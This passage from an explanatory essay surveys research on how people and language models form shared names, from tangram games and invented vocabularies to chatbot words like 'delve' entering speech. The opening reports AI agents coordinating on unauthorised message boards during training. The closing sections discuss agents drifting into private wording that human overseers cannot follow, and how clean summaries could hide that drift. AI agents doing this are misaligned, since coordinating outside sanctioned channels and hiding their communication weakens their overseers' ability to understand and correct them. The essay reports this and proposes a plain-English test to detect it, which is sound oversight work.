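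The largest uncertainty is whether the conventions were new in July. OpenAI says that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and one researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, but habits rewarded in training could have persisted in a model's weights, in which case some conventions would not be spontaneous in the sense used here. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The "zz" probably began on this board, because it suited the way the store sorted its entries. HOLD and VETO could be older, and the messages from the training boards would show whether agents were already using them in May.

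## Codes formed between people and language models

The agents on the Hugging Face message board wrote mainly for one another. A person who works with a language model also needs names for things, and the two could build a code that neither would have made alone. People build such codes with each other whenever they keep talking about the same objects, usually without noticing.

### How two people shorten a description

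In 1986 Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people play a matching game with tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes and have no established names. One person described the figures, and the other tried to put them in the same order. As they repeated this with the same figures over several rounds, the descriptions became shorter. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from this kind of game, in which "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" eventually became "the dinosaur".

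Psychologists call such a label a conceptual pact, because it holds only between the people who settled on it. A new partner may respond more slowly to the label or find it confusing, according to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026). In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of baskets. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". Another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which is plain English but wouldn't tell anyone who wasn't there which basket they meant.

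Robert Hawkins and colleagues later collected a large set of tangram games and found in their 2020 study that small words such as "the" and "with" tended to disappear, leaving mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each pair settled on stable labels, which grew more different from those of other pairs. In 2023 they modelled how pacts between two people can grow into the norms of a community. Someone who has found that several partners understand "the dinosaur" has good reason to try it with the next one. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) retell Hawkins's everyday example of a patient who first asks a nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle and a week later just asks for "back meds".

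### An invented vocabulary for a person and a model

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of models and 15 mixed pairs on the same referential game. The model was always the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The game used 27 pictures, each showing one, two or three copies of one of three shapes in one of three colours.

The players first studied made-up words, such as "watopo", for 15 of the pictures. The words had no structure. Players could use only a few letters, which kept people from writing English. The model had the list of words in its prompt, while people had to memorise them. Over four rounds, the players took turns naming a picture for the other to pick out of four. At the end, each player named all 27 pictures, including 12 new ones.

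Pairs of people chose correctly 52 per cent of the time in the first round and 80 per cent in the fourth. Pairs of models started at about 70 per cent and hardly improved. Mixed pairs improved over the rounds but reached only 66 per cent. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

In the final test, people paired with people used about 23 different words for the 27 pictures, while models paired with models used about 17. The models' words were longer, and their parts came in a more fixed order. Some people doubled a word to show number, so "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. Mixed pairs were closer to human pairs than to model pairs in word length, number of different words and variety of word parts. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner.

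Some of this resemblance is automatic, since one player in every mixed pair is a person. The program also replaced a picture's old word in the model's list with the latest one, apparently even when the person had chosen the new word. Part of the model's flexibility was therefore built in, whereas a person who has spent half an hour learning a word can't discard it so easily.

The team's earlier study, *Searching for Structure*, paired models with each other instead of with people. In its most structured vocabulary, "ginupitite" meant three copies of the second shape, whether they were orange, green or blue. When the models passed their words on to new learners, the share of distinct words in a vocabulary fell from 71 to 52 per cent over eight generations, and the words grew longer.

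Such a vocabulary can still do well in the game. Suppose one of the other 14 practice pictures differs from the target only in colour, and the program picks the three wrong choices at random. That picture has a 3 in 14 chance of being among them, in which case the listener has an even chance of guessing right. A pair with no words for colour would therefore succeed 1 − (3/14 × 1/2) = 89 per cent of the time. Ambiguity lowers the success rate only slightly, and the models could easily store long words.

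### Whether models shorten their messages for a person

Hua and Artzi tested five models in a game where a speaker describes photographs to a listener, and each photograph comes up six times. When the models were speakers, GPT-4 played the listener in place of a person. The three strongest models wrote longer messages as the game went on, and the other two mostly repeated themselves. The strong models behaved like people only when they were told to shorten every message and reuse the same words. GPT-4 was much better as a listener than as a speaker, and its accuracy improved as it read the increasingly short descriptions that people had written in earlier games.

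In a later version without pictures, the speaker had to describe an object such as a dustpan without using its name. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, found that newer models still did not shorten their descriptions. People shortened theirs to an average of 17.3 characters, excluding the 35.5 per cent of human speakers who kept changing their wording, probably because many had misread the instructions.

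Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested GPT-5 with real human partners. Each pair described ten tangrams five times, swapping roles after every turn:

| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

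People started with 20 words per description, and the copies of GPT-5 started with 58. The two copies solved the task without saving any effort. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. People mostly compared the figures to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed triangles and angles.

Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but remained well behind human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well with short messages, so length was not the main obstacle. The researchers suspect that partners need a similar way of seeing the figures before they can agree on a name, which two copies of one model have from the start.

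In Zeng and colleagues' basket game, the partners could also ask each other questions. When GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions, its human partners placed 85 per cent of the baskets correctly in the first round, but accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points a round after that. The drop overstates the language problem, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The researchers had switched off its reasoning to make it answer quickly. Some people tried to clear up misunderstandings but gave up.

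Two models that repeat each other's wording may not have agreed on anything. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing descriptions of the same figure from two separate pairs, at about the same stage of the game. People's wording matched much less across separate pairs than within a real pair, but GPT-5's matched just as well, so its shared wording came from the model's habits and not from the conversation. The models also used about 129 words per round, against 21 for people. Jones and colleagues did see their model pairs improve sharply after the first block, which suggests that the models learned something from each other, perhaps which of their usual descriptions worked.

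Training can change this behaviour. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues had models play with each other and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked. When the trained speaker played with people, its descriptions of photographs shrank by 41 per cent over a game while accuracy rose, and by the fourth mention of a picture people responded 52 per cent faster. A speaker trained only for success made its messages 7 per cent longer, and one trained only for brevity left its listener, another model, with accuracy close to chance. As in the experiment with "zop", short names that worked emerged only under pressure for both success and brevity. The trained speaker also kept to words that people understood, although it had practised only with models.

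The evidence up to GPT-5.2 therefore suggests that ordinary models do not develop short names with a person unless someone trains or instructs them to. Stronger models might, since only the most capable models in GlossoGen invented codes, but they also had a time limit and could discuss their methods.

### What memory across conversations changes

Each of these games fit into one conversation, so the model could reread everything the pair had written. When an ordinary conversation ends, only the person remembers the pact. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of two people who first arrange to meet on the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building and later just say "on the patio". A model without memory would need the full description every time, so the person has little reason to shorten it.

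A saved note that explains "the patio" removes this obstacle. The pact can then last for months, and later pacts can build on it. But the assistant has to keep each user's notes separate, because applying one user's names to everybody would confuse the others, just as a human pair's label confuses a new partner. Old notes can also mislead, as outdated entries did in Talebirad and colleagues' experiments. A person who starts calling another place "the patio" would have to make sure the model updated its note.

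### Chatbot words in speech and writing

A model can also affect a person's vocabulary without the two agreeing on anything. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) says the overuse probably comes from training on human feedback. It also cites an estimate that at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts added to the medical database PubMed in 2024 had been processed with language models.

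*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common words across 2.5 million scientific papers. After 2022, 796 of them became markedly more frequent, 199 (including "good" and "happen") declined, and 71 rose and then fell. "Delve" peaked in 2024. In total, about 7 per cent of the common words changed. The paper calls the affected vocabulary negligible beside the tens of millions of different words in the papers, but most of those must be extremely rare. The effect extends beyond English and beyond science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words GPT-4.1 overuses had become more common in news writing, while comparable words had not.

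To test whether people have adopted these words, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied speech, because a writer may have pasted the words in. They took 737,083 hours of podcasts and kept only unscripted conversation. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with other words whose use had changed in the same way before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from 22 to 63 per cent. The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, and there was no increase in sports podcasts.

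Use of "delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell to 15 per cent below the prediction in science and technology, though "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. Newer models use "delve" less, and by then many people knew it as a sign of machine writing. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes how people can begin to associate a word with AI as it spreads, and how some then avoid it.

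It is hard to prove that ChatGPT caused any of this, because nobody can observe the same years without it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, but no significant rise for "delve", and notes that models may have amplified words that were already becoming fashionable. Yakura and colleagues used their comparison to try to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. When they applied the same method to 28 earlier dates, they found almost no change, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation. Their comparison still cannot rule out that some of the words would have become popular in 2023 anyway.

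An experiment with 496 people gives stronger causal evidence on a narrower question. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. A chatbot can therefore change which word a person uses, at least for a few minutes. The experiment does not establish how much of the change in podcasts happened this way, and people also pick up words from one another.

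### Whether borrowed words make a hybrid code

The two senses of a hybrid code, what it is made of and who made it, apply differently to these findings:

| Case | Mixes human language with machine-made elements? | Shaped by both? |
|---|---|---|
| A person and Llama 3 with made-up words | no, it contains no human language | yes |
| A person and GPT-5 describing tangrams | no, the descriptions are English | hardly, since GPT-5 rarely took up people's names |
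| A person and the model trained to be brief | no, the descriptions are English | partly, since the model chose the words and could see which ones people understood |
| People who say "delve" more often | no, the word is old | only in how often people use it |

The made-up vocabulary is the clearest hybrid, although researchers had asked the players to develop it. The short names for photographs are a weaker case, since they are jargon that a person and a model share for the length of a game.

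"Delve" does not qualify, because nobody needs to learn a new meaning to understand someone who uses it instead of "explore". If a change in frequency were enough, all of English would have become a hybrid code as soon as chatbots affected anyone's choice of words, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. A word would qualify if people adopted a meaning that machines had given it, as in the earlier example of engineers and "clean null".

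### When a person stops being an anchor

Premise 4 of the argument for new codes is that nothing holds the system to human language, but a human partner usually does. The person knows no other code, forgets long lists and can ask what a message means. When a person and a model had trouble in the basket game, they usually used more English. People who described baskets to GPT-5.2 ended up in much longer conversations than people who described them to other people.

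But people learn, unlike the fixed partner in Facebook's experiment, so a human partner may not keep the language from changing. An expert who works with an assistant every day can learn to follow abbreviations that would have been unclear in the first week, and then has no reason to object to them. The expert's understanding doesn't help anyone who checks the work later, and a complete transcript may not be enough for them to follow it. In a 1989 experiment cited by Zeng and colleagues, people who overheard a whole matching game understood the descriptions less well than the player who could take part.

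Long projects give people and assistants more chances to shorten their names for things. The human tangram players cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6 in five rounds, and a project may mention the same component hundreds of times. If the assistant keeps notes, its names can stay in use after the people who agreed to them have left. A new employee would struggle to understand them, much as a stranger would struggle with "the one we worked hard on last time".

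People's need to understand AI agents constrains the agents' language least when people see only summaries of what the agents say to each other. That need then affects only the agent that writes the summary, and the other agents can use any wording that works among themselves. A clear summary may even hide changes in the agents' language, because people have no trouble reading the summary.

A company could check for such drift with the plain-English test suggested for Emergence's towns, by giving the agents' original messages to both a team member and an outsider who knows the kind of work. If the outsider does much worse, the wording has become private to the team, however good the summaries are.
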